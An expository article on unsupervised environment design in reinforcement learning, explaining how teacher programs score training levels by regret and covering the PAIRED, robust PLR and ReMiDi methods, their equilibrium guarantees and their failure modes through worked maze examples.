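# Unsupervised environment design and how training environments are scored

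## Levels, teachers and the problem of generalisation

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer supplies a type of environment with some features left open, such as a maze whose walls can be placed anywhere. A program called the teacher, which may be very simple, repeatedly fills in those features while the agent, or student, trains on the results. The aim is to train a student that can cope with environments it has never seen. There are far more candidate environments than the student has time for, so the teacher gives each one a score meant to estimate how useful training on it would be. Most of the field's successes and failures depend on how reliable these scores are.

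### Why narrow training fails

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained agents in a 2D simulator to steer a small wheeled robot to a goal using a laser scanner. They used four map generators. The "sparse" generator scattered obstacles over open floor, while the others built mazes, irregular networks of passages, and tiled layouts that mixed open areas with corridors and clutter. Each specialist agent trained on one kind of map for 100 million steps and was then tested on 1,000 maps of every kind. The sparse specialist reached the goal on 99.5% of sparse maps but only 3.3% of mazes, and it crashed in the rest of the mazes.

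The robot, the scanner and the task were the same in both tests. The simulator generated new training maps every million steps, so the agent had not simply memorised them. It had learned a behaviour that suits open floor, probably something close to heading for the goal and swerving around obstacles. In a maze, the straight line to the goal usually runs into a wall.

Training on harder maps was not enough by itself to make an agent generalise. The agent trained only on mazes scored 84.6% on sparse maps but 41.9% on the tiled layouts, where it mostly ran out of time. An agent trained on equal shares of all four kinds of map averaged 91.5%. It did as well on mazes as the maze-only agent (76.7% against 75.1%), although mazes made up only a quarter of its training.

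Agents can also fail by memorising their training levels, a problem researchers measured some years earlier. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-style game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues then asked how many training levels it takes to prevent this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose, agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. In random mazes, a sizeable gap between training and test performance remained with 20,000 levels.

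Agents tend to memorise mazes because the solution to one is little help in solving the next. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with mazes whose walls and goal are invisible. An agent with memory can bump around until it recognises which training maze it is in, then follow the route it knows. An agent trained on 128 mazes succeeded 85% of the time on those mazes, but only about as often as a random policy on new ones.

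More training on the same levels does not always help either. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of Heist, a maze game with keys. After 25 million steps, the agents' average reward was 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.54, and 3.00 on unseen levels, where random play scored 3.15. These were small training runs, and a better algorithm can do more with the same data. Zisselman and colleagues also trained on 200 levels, and their agent solved 74% of unseen Heist levels by exploring whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed about what to do. UED changes the levels instead and leaves the student's learning algorithm mostly unchanged.

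### How the student learns

A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent acts: given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each possible action. One attempt at an environment is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Most students also learn a value function V, a prediction of the return they will get from their current situation s. After each step the student can compare its old prediction with what it now knows. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

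δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose a student in a maze predicts a return of 0.3, then turns a corner, sees the goal and raises its prediction to 0.9. It has received no reward yet, so with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The positive error means things went better than the student expected.

A single error of this kind covers only one step, and a good turn may pay off much later. The student therefore needs an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went after an action than the value function predicted. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the errors from the current step onwards, giving less weight to distant ones:

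Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum reaches. At λ = 0 only the immediate error counts, so the estimate is steady from one episode to the next but inherits the value function's mistakes. At λ = 1 the sum equals the return the student got minus the return it predicted. Mistakes in the value function then no longer bias the direction of learning, but the estimate varies widely with the luck of each episode. Practitioners choose a value in between. This choice also affects some of the best-known teacher scores, which reuse the same advantages and become inaccurate when the value function is inaccurate.

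Most UED work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), to turn advantages into a better policy. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates an advantage for every action in it. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the rest. Repeated passes over the same data can make a policy much worse, so PPO stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved a set proportion, typically 20%, from its old value in the favoured direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with random play scored at 0 and the best result at 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82. The version without it averaged −0.39, largely because training on one task left the agent far worse than random.

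PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one, so the student learns only from levels it has just played, and it learns almost nothing from some of them. If the student always solves a level and its value function has learned to predict this, every advantage is close to zero. The same happens on an unsolvable level once the value function predicts failure. Time spent on either kind of level is largely wasted, and randomly generated levels may include a great many of both.

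### Levels and the generalisation objective

Researchers in this field formally model an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, a reward function and a discount factor. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not see the whole state, as when a maze agent sees only the cells around it. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) added a set Θ of free parameters that the designer leaves open, which makes the model an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP.

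Choosing a value θ for all the free parameters turns the underspecified environment into an ordinary POMDP. This fully specified environment is called a level, and the level space is the set of all levels the parameters can produce. (Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change between time steps, for example as shifting forces on a robot, and treat these changes as part of one setting.) Level spaces get large quickly. A maze grid with 100 cells, each wall or floor, has 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, about 10³⁰. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) presents a benchmark for four-legged robots in which a level is a list of eight numbers for slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks, plus a random seed.

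Write U_θ(π) for the average return of policy π on level θ. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state the objective as the student's expected return on the levels it will meet after training:

J(π) = E[U_θ(π)], with θ drawn from P_test

Even if P_test were available, a student trained on levels drawn from it may not generalise well, because it maximises an average over the sample, and the sample can misrepresent the distribution. Zisselman and colleagues trained on 200 maze levels and measured a gap of 38.8% between training and test performance, although the training and test levels came from the same distribution. Generalisation is harder in UED because P_test is unknown. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers can describe positions the objects might take, but they may not know which arrangements are typical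 or which unusual ones will occur.

So the teacher works with a substitute for P_test, a training distribution P_train that it is free to choose and change. Yuan and colleagues argue that the teacher should pick levels that update the policy in the same direction as P_test would. Nobody can check this during training, because the check would require P_test. Every score is therefore a proxy for this requirement, and has to be evaluated afterwards by testing the policy on levels kept out of training.

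### The teacher-student loop

All UED methods follow the same basic cycle. The teacher proposes some levels and scores each one, usually after the student has attempted it. The student trains mainly on the levels with high scores. Training changes the student, so the scores go out of date and the cycle repeats until the policy stops improving or the computing budget runs out. The teacher can be a neural network that learns to build levels, but *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also lists simpler mechanisms, such as sampling, search, mutation, or replay of stored levels.

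That paper also describes how the student's training data changes in two ways at once, which complicates learning. Under any learning algorithm, the student visits different parts of an environment as its policy changes. An adaptive teacher also changes the mixture of levels in response to the student's past results. A bad score can therefore do lasting harm, because it affects what the student learns, and the student's behaviour then affects the next round of scores.

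Dennis and colleagues describe a teacher as a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. Several older practices fit that description and remain the standard alternatives to newer methods.

Domain randomisation is the simplest teacher. It draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, often uniform over the level space, regardless of the student's ability. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a teacher that assigns every level the same utility. It takes little compute and doesn't rely on a score that could be wrong, but random draws seldom produce structure. For example, blocks dropped at random on a grid rarely form corridors. When Dennis and colleagues tested students on a hand-drawn labyrinth, those trained with domain randomisation solved it in none of 50 trials, while those trained with PAIRED, the regret-based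 teacher introduced in the same paper, solved it in 40%.

The performance of domain randomisation also depends heavily on the chosen training distribution. Gilewicz and colleagues trained a Unitree Go1 robot on uniformly random terrain and, for comparison, on the same sort of terrain scaled down to a tenth of its difficulty. On random test terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, the success rate was 34.9% after training on the full-difficulty terrain and 61.6% after training on the easier terrain. Neither version adapts to the student, so if an adaptive teacher happens to begin with easy levels, its adaptation could be credited with gains that come from the easy levels.

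In a hand-made curriculum, a person decides in advance what counts as harder. The version for legged robots in the same benchmark arranges terrain in rows of rising difficulty. A group of simulated robots moves up a row when at least half of them succeed, and down when they cover on average less than half the distance they were told to walk, so the curriculum still reacts to the student. Across five robots and four sets of test levels each, it was among the statistically best of fourteen methods in 13 of 20 comparisons. ACCEL, an adaptive UED method that edits promising levels, was in that top group in 11, and domain randomisation on uniform levels in none. A hand-made curriculum is therefore hard to beat where there is an obvious scale of difficulty. UED is more useful where there is no such scale, as in mazes, where moving one wall can make a trivial level unsolvable.

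Worst-case adversarial training uses a teacher that looks for levels on which the student's return is as low as possible, rather than starting with easy ones, in the hope that a student who can handle those levels can handle any other. But no level gives a lower return than an impossible one, so this objective favours levels that no student can solve. Dennis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that could apply forces to its joints. They capped the adversary's strength and raised the cap over 300 rounds of training. Once they removed the cap, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed. In the labyrinth test, students trained by a worst-case teacher succeeded in 10% of trials.

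### From automatic curricula to a named field

Programs were choosing training tasks before the term "unsupervised environment design" existed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lists several earlier examples as automatic curriculum learning. One used a generator network to propose goals of suitable difficulty for the agent. Reverse curricula started the agent next to its goal and moved the starting point steadily further away. PowerPlay searched for new tasks alongside an increasingly general problem solver, and Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning picked the sub-task whose learning curve was currently steepest. Later work used both intermediate difficulty and rate of improvement as scores for whole levels.

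POET invented its own environments. It kept a growing collection of obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, each paired with its own neural network controller. The algorithm made new courses by altering old ones and kept those that seemed within reach after some further training. It periodically tried controllers on each other's courses, so that a controller from one course could replace the one on another. POET solved courses that neither direct training from scratch nor a curriculum leading straight towards them could solve. A successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), continued the search for a process that never runs out of new problems, and noted that the original still struggled to balance creativity against optimisation.

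POET produces a collection of specialists, each with its own course. Dennis and colleagues wanted one policy for the whole level space, and they objected that POET wastes computation by generating many environments and discarding those that miss a manually chosen reward threshold. Their 2020 paper named and formalised the problem of unsupervised environment design, and proposed regret as the quantity a teacher should maximise.

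### Five example levels

Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets there:

regret = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π), where π* is the best possible policy for level θ

Five small levels show how a score uses this quantity. In each, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the student's average return equals p, its share of successful attempts.

The mastered level is an open room with the goal in plain view, and the student never fails. The half-solved level is a maze that the student gets through half the time, though a perfect agent would always succeed. In the key level, the goal is behind a locked door, and the student fetches the key by accident in about one of every fifty attempts. In the impossible level, the goal is walled in. In the coin-flip level, two identical doors lead out of the starting room, one to the goal and one to a dead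 end. A fair coin flip determines which is which on each attempt, so no agent can succeed more than half the time on average.

| Level | Success rate p | Best achievable return | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Key | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Success rate alone cannot reproduce the last column. The half-solved and coin-flip levels have the same p, yet the student has a good deal to gain on the half-solved level and nothing to gain on the coin-flip level. The key level has the highest regret of the five, but ten attempts at it will all fail about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the teacher then cannot tell it from the impossible level by success rate. The regrets in the table are exact only because the best achievable returns are given. For most real levels these returns are unknown,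 so the teacher has to score levels from what it can observe. The following sections test each score on these same five levels.

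## Regret as the teacher's objective

Since the best achievable return is usually unknown, regret is an awkward thing to maximise, and the case for it comes from comparing it with simpler objectives. Write score(π, θ) for the score of level θ when the student's current policy is π. The main early methods correspond to these choices:

- constant utility: score(π, θ) = C
- worst-case return: score(π, θ) = −U_θ(π)
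- regret: score(π, θ) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

As before, U_θ(π) is the average return of policy π on level θ. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) write the best policy for level θ as π*_θ, with a subscript because the best policy can differ between levels. Regret therefore compares the student, which must use one policy for every level, with the best policy for each level.

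| Level | Constant utility | Worst-case return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | C | −1 | 0 |
| Half-solved | C | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key | C | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Impossible | C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | C | −0.5 | 0 |

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the constant score to represent domain randomisation. The worst-case teacher chooses the impossible level, and the key level is a close second. Regret is highest on the key level, second highest on the half-solved level, and 0 on the levels where the student has nothing to gain.

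Training against a worst-case teacher can also make a student too cautious. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give the example of a robot that must decide whether to fetch a bowl without knowing which of three cabinets holds it. The robot cannot unlock one of the cabinets, and a failed attempt is penalized. The worst-case teacher assigns some probability to the locked cabinet, so the student behaves worse than it should when the bowl is always in a cabinet it can open.

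### Ranking two policies

The same objectives can rank policies as well as levels. For example, we might choose between two policies on three levels whose best achievable returns are 1, 1 and 0, so the third level is impossible.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| Policy A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
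| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.3 |

The average ranks A higher. The lowest return cannot separate the policies, because every policy gets 0 on the impossible level. Regret subtracts each policy's return from what was achievable, so the impossible level drops out of the comparison. A's regrets are 0, 0.5 and 0, and B's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. B has the smaller maximum, which makes it the minimax regret choice. In general, a minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

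π_MMR = argmin over π of max over θ of [U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)]

Whether B is the better policy depends on how often each level turns up after training. If all three turn up equally often, A earns more. If those frequencies are unknown, B is safer, because it never falls more than 0.3 short of the best possible return, while A can fall 0.5 short. Dennis and colleagues concede that UED may be unnecessary where a designer can model the test environment accurately, as in many games.

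Decision theorists call this kind of problem a decision under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues trace the uniform average to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald, and minimax regret to Leonard Savage. They also proved that, in finite environments, nearly any sensible way of ranking policies corresponds to some teacher, so choosing a teacher is much the same as choosing a decision rule. The main requirement is that a policy never ranks above another if its best result on any level is below the other's worst.

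Minimax regret also differs from a worst-case rule that leaves out impossible levels. Suppose a student earns 0.2 on a level where the best possible return is 0.4, and 0.5 on an easier level where it is 1. Its regret is 0.2 on the first level and 0.5 on the second, so a regret-maximising teacher picks the second, even though the student earns less on the first. Lanier and colleagues' method, FARR, instead has the teacher seek the student's lowest return, but penalises the teacher for any level on which no policy could earn at least a chosen return. They used the same game-solving procedure to approximate the solutions for FARR, regret and the plain worst-case objective. In a gridworld and three simulated robot tasks, FARR's students had the highest worst-case reward on feasible levels. FARR optimises exactly that measure, so the result is only weak evidence against regret in general, but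 a designer who needs a high minimum return should not expect minimising regret to provide it.

### The equilibrium guarantee

In their robustness argument, Dennis and colleagues treat training as a zero-sum game where the teacher's payoff is the student's regret and the student's payoff is minus that regret. Ordinary students maximise return instead, but the argument still applies. For any fixed mix of levels, the best achievable returns do not depend on what the student does, so raising the average return is the same as lowering the average regret.

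Suppose training then settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Call the student's average regret there v. No level can have regret above v, or the teacher would switch to it, so v is also the student's largest regret. Every other policy must have an average regret of at least v on the teacher's mix of levels, or the student would switch to it. A policy's largest regret is never below its average, so every other policy's largest regret is also at least v. The student's policy is therefore a minimax regret policy.

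The three-level example shows how the players get there if A and B are the only policies. When the teacher splits its time evenly between the two solvable levels, the student moves towards A, whose average regret is 0.25 against B's 0.3. All of A's regret is on level 2, so the teacher shifts to that level, and the student switches to B. B has the same regret on both solvable levels, so the teacher gains nothing by shifting again. This outcome is stable as long as the teacher uses level 2 at least 60% of the time, since below that share A would again have the lower average regret.

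A small maximum regret does not yet mean that the student solves every level it could solve. For that, Dennis and colleagues add conditions on the rewards and on the available policies:

- Every return counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than any failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
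- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof compares other policies with that all-round policy, whose regret is at most S_max − S_min on solvable levels and F_max − F_min on unsolvable ones. Both bounds are smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, so its maximum regret is larger than the all-round policy's and it cannot be a minimax regret policy. Every minimax regret policy must therefore solve every solvable level.

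Maximizing the average return doesn't guarantee this. In a counterexample from the same paper, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success. Five other policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each failing a different level. They average 80 under uniform weights, so they rank above the policy that never fails. Under any other fixed weighting, at least one of the five still averages 80 or more. The steady policy's largest regret is 25, while theirs is 100. Maximizing the worst-case return can also go wrong, because it favors a policy that earns 0 on two levels over one that earns 100 and −1, even though the first succeeds on neither level.

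### Premises that fail in practice

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) cite this guarantee as the reason most UED work maximises regret. Actual training runs do not meet the guarantee's assumptions.

The teacher does not receive the student's exact regret, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as intractable in complex environments. A teacher could train a fresh agent on every candidate level, as FARR does, but this is slow. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses FARR as a baseline on tasks such as keeping a simulated robot from falling, giving each fresh agent 50,000 PPO steps and adding only three levels per round. The paper points out that PPO may still miss the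 best policy on a hard level, particularly if an agent would normally need practice on easier levels first.

There is also little reason to expect training to reach an equilibrium. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that gradient-based learning with several agents has no convergence guarantee in practice and often fails to converge. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) provides convergence guarantees for its own formulation of the problem.

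The premise about policies can also fail, because a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible may not exist, or the student's network may be too small to represent it. If two levels look identical to the student but require different actions, some regret will remain however long the student trains.

Even the theorem's reward conditions fail in the mazes Dennis and colleagues used for their own experiments. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and failing earns 0. Successes therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, while the slowest success beats failure by only 0.1. The conclusion might still hold if some policy reached every reachable goal quickly, since its regret would then be smaller than the regret from failing any of those levels. But the theorem as stated does not cover this case, so the evidence for regret in mazes has to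 come from experiments.

### How PAIRED works

Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED, gets around the unknown best policy by training a second student. Each round goes as follows:

1. A neural network, the generator, builds a level. In the maze experiments it works on a 13 × 13 grid, where it places the student's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks one at a time.
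2. The protagonist, which is the student the designer wants to train, plays several episodes on the level. The antagonist, the second student, plays several episodes on the same level.
3. The program computes the return gap, which stands in for regret:

   return gap = highest antagonist return − mean protagonist return

4. The generator receives the gap as its reward. PPO updates all three networks, and the next round begins.

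On an impossible level both students get 0, so the gap is 0 and the generator gets no reward. It gets a reward only when it builds a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist does worse on.

The speed bonus in the maze reward also steers the generator towards easy mazes first. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 10 steps and the other in 100, with a limit of 250. The gaps between their rewards are about 0.96 and 0.64, so the generator gets a higher reward for the easier maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, that gap closes and the generator has to find a harder maze. Dennis and colleagues expected this to produce a curriculum without anyone defining difficulty.

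In the published algorithm, the students' rewards also depend on the gap, which the antagonist tries to widen and the protagonist tries to close. When Dennis and colleagues trained both students on the ordinary maze reward instead, the students solved longer mazes. They suspect that the gap is too noisy for a student to learn from, because it varies with the other student's luck. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library that reimplements the main UED methods, trains both students on the ordinary reward.

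The equilibrium argument carries over to PAIRED only if the antagonist and the generator act as one player, jointly choosing a level and a way of playing it to maximize the gap. The antagonist then plays the chosen level optimally, and the gap equals the protagonist's true regret. The training procedure doesn't ensure this coordination. For the case without coordination, Dennis and colleagues proved only that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the gap on the generator's chosen level cannot be positive. If any other level had a positive gap, the generator would have chosen that one. This result can hold even when both the protagonist and the antagonist play badly.

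### The maze experiments

The students in Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments saw only a 5 × 5 patch of cells at a time and used recurrent networks, which can remember earlier observations. The experiments compared PAIRED with three other teachers. Domain randomisation placed the start, the goal and the blocks uniformly at random. A worst-case teacher used the same kind of generator as PAIRED but had no antagonist, and its reward was minus the protagonist's return. A population version of the worst-case teacher, used as a rough stand-in for POET, drew its generators and students from pools of three.

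During training, only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer solvable routes, and its students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with the other methods. This result depended on how the generator built its levels. When it instead chose the contents of each grid cell in turn, the solved routes averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the design described above. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained cell-by-cell generator makes too many impossible mazes. Neither student can learn from these, so the gap between the students' scores gives the generator no signal for improvement.

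They then tested the students on six kinds of maze, with ten trials for each of five training runs. Two kinds differed from the training mazes only in their number of blocks, and a third, Four Rooms, usually allowed a nearly straight path to the goal. The hard tests were 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, all designed by hand. PAIRED did much better than domain randomisation and the worst-case teacher on all three. In Maze, it succeeded in 18% of trials, while the other two methods never succeeded.

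The ranking is clear, but the numbers are small. A rate of 18% is nine successes in fifty trials, and most of them could have come from one or two of the five runs. Dennis and colleagues chose the settings for these tests using a validation set that included a different maze and a different labyrinth, so the test layouts were new but of a type already used for tuning. The settings also differed between experiments, since the students that solved the longest mazes in training had learned from the ordinary reward, while those in the transfer tests had learned from the return gap. In PAIRED, two students gather experience, and *JaxUED* counts the steps of both when it gives each method the same training budget.

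In a second test, on the hopping robot, PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible at full strength, which the worst-case adversary did not. The resulting policy also coped better when Dennis and colleagues changed the robot's mass and the friction. Others have found PAIRED harder to use than these results suggest. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) documents unstable training and proposes fixes.

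### When the antagonist is weak

A NeurIPS reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' paper objected that the return gap should clearly give systematically wrong estimates of regret, since there was little reason to expect the antagonist to play better than the protagonist. The five example levels show how large the error can be if each student plays ten episodes per level and we compare an antagonist exactly as good as the protagonist with a perfect one.

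| Level | True regret | Average gap, equal antagonist | Average gap, perfect antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the half-solved level, an antagonist as skilled as the protagonist is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Its highest return is then 1, and the gap matches the regret. On the key level, it succeeds at least once only about 18% of the time. In two rounds out of three, both students fail every attempt and the gap is exactly 0, as it would be on the impossible level. The generator receives about three times as much reward for a half-solved maze as for a key level, although the key level has nearly twice the regret. The reward therefore does little to encourage key levels, and the antagonist gets little practice at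 fetching keys without them.

The coin-flip level has the opposite problem, which a better antagonist does not fix. The highest of ten returns reflects the antagonist's luckiest attempt, so even a perfect antagonist appears to beat the protagonist by 0.5. Using the antagonist's mean return would remove this error, but when the two players are equally skilled, it would also reduce the average gap on the half-solved and key levels to zero.

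So and colleagues describe the key-level failure in their safety tasks. When a level is hard but feasible, both students fail at first, so the estimated regret is 0 and the antagonist, whose reward is the gap between their returns, gets no learning signal. Gur and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites. PAIRED failed to learn there, partly because the two students had very similar returns early in training, which gave the generator almost no signal.

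Gur and colleagues' alternative, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever student did better in the current round as the antagonist. Its gap is the higher return minus the average of the two, which is half the absolute difference between them, so it never becomes negative when the usual antagonist falls behind. The gap is still zero when both students fail equally, as they might on a shopping page where only one of many buttons is correct. Gur and colleagues therefore added a second term to the generator's objective that rewards simpler websites while the better student's returns are low. With both changes, the agents exceeded 80% success on the easiest versions of the test tasks.

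The flexible rule does not always help. Dennis and colleagues had already tried it in their mazes, where students trained with it did worse than those trained with a fixed antagonist, though still better than those trained with domain randomisation or the worst-case teacher. They attribute the difference to the generator's inability to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity changes from round to round.

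## Limits of exact regret

PAIRED can estimate regret incorrectly because its antagonist is imperfect, but some problems would remain even if the teacher had the exact regret of every level. A teacher that maximises regret may keep choosing levels on which the student has nothing left to learn. Its choice of levels may also mislead the student about how often hidden facts about the world are true.

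### Regret that no policy can remove

Suppose two levels are T-shaped corridors that differ only in where the goal is: at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. The student cannot see the goal, and the episode ends when the student reaches the end of either arm. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If the student turns left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q on the left-goal level and q on the right-goal level. The larger of these is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the student turns each way half the time.

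The coin-flip level among the five examples poses the same choice, but its regret is 0 because the flip happens inside the level and even the best policy for that level earns only 0.5. If the designer lets the teacher set the result of the flip, for instance by making the random seed a level parameter, the level becomes two levels with a regret of 0.5 each, even though nothing has changed for the student.

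Hidden information has this effect only when it changes what the student should do. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that zero regret is possible whenever a single action is best in every situation the student might be in, even if the student cannot tell those situations apart. When the best actions conflict, some regret remains, and a more accurate internal representation of the world cannot remove it.

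Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, split the average regret on a mix of levels into two parts:

average regret = (best single policy's average return − student's average return) + irreducible regret

Irreducible regret is the lowest average regret any single policy can reach on the mix. On an even mix of the two corridors, every policy averages a return of 0.5, so the part in brackets is 0 and all of the 0.5 regret is irreducible.

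### Why training stagnates

The example can also include an ordinary maze on which the student's regret is 0.4. With practice, the student could bring this down to 0. But regret on the corridors is higher, at 0.5, so the teacher shows each corridor half the time and never shows the maze. If the student got worse at the maze and its regret there rose above 0.5, the teacher would return to the maze, but only until the regret fell below 0.5 again.

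Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. The student already has a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 0.5 and no policy has a smaller one. A student that also solved the maze every time would have one too, and the objective scores both policies equally. If the teacher chose levels more randomly or adapted more slowly, the student would train on some mazes, but it would still spend much of its time on levels where it cannot improve.

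Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much this weakens the equilibrium guarantee by bounding how far a minimax regret policy can fall short of the best single policy on the levels it encounters after training. Apart from an allowance for imperfect training, the bound is the minimax regret over the whole level space minus the irreducible regret on those later levels. If the student later encounters only ordinary mazes, the bound is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so a student that fails 40% of its attempts at a solvable maze is still within the bound.

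### Refining the objective

One possible repair is to reapply minimax regret at every point in an episode, counting only the levels that fit what the student has seen so far. Beukman and colleagues show that this can make a policy much worse. In their example, a student bets $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. Following the clue earns $98 on average in either level, which is a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the clue, and minimax regret ignores how likely each one is. The student must therefore bet at random to guard against both, which raises its regret to $100.

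Their own refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, changes the student's behaviour only in situations that earlier stages of training never produce. It works as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, which gives a student policy and a set of levels that the teacher uses.
2. Fix the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when this policy plays those levels.
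3. Take those levels away from the teacher and solve the game again on the rest. The student may change its behaviour only where step 2 has not fixed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first stage fixes the student's behaviour in the corridors as an even choice between left and right. The teacher then has to turn to the maze, where the student can reduce its regret from 0.4 to 0 if the maze looks different from the corridors. Beukman and colleagues prove that these stages never raise the student's largest regret over the whole level space, and that each new stage leaves regret unchanged on the levels already used. The worst regret on the remaining levels never rises, but it may fall less than it could have, because some of those levels can begin like a level from an earlier stage, where the student's behaviour is already fixed.

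### How ReMiDi works

Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these stages. It builds on robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), a method from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Robust PLR generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains the student only on stored levels.

ReMiDi first runs robust PLR for a fixed period, 1,000 iterations in the maze experiments, and assumes that training has roughly converged. It then starts a new, empty buffer. For each candidate level, the program replays the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the resulting observations. It rejects the candidate if it looks the same as an earlier level for the whole episode. Otherwise the candidate competes for a place in the new buffer based on its regret. The student trains on the new buffer,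 but only on the parts of each episode that differ from the earlier levels. After another fixed period the program starts another buffer, up to a set number.

The theoretical version keeps a separate policy for each stage, but the practical version updates a single neural network throughout. Training on new situations can therefore change how the student behaves in old ones, so the practical version preserves the earlier results only approximately.

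### The experiments

Beukman and colleagues scored levels by exact regret wherever they could compute it, so errors in estimating regret could not explain the results. Their simplest test had six levels, each a single choice between two actions. When every level had its own observation, an ordinary regret-maximising teacher brought the student's regret to 0 on all six. They then made the levels share observations in pairs, with rewards chosen so that the lowest possible worst-case regret was 1.0 for the first pair and 0.175 for each of the other two. The ordinary teacher soon showed only the first pair, and the student did not reach the lowest possible regret on the others. A student trained with ReMiDi reached it on all three pairs.

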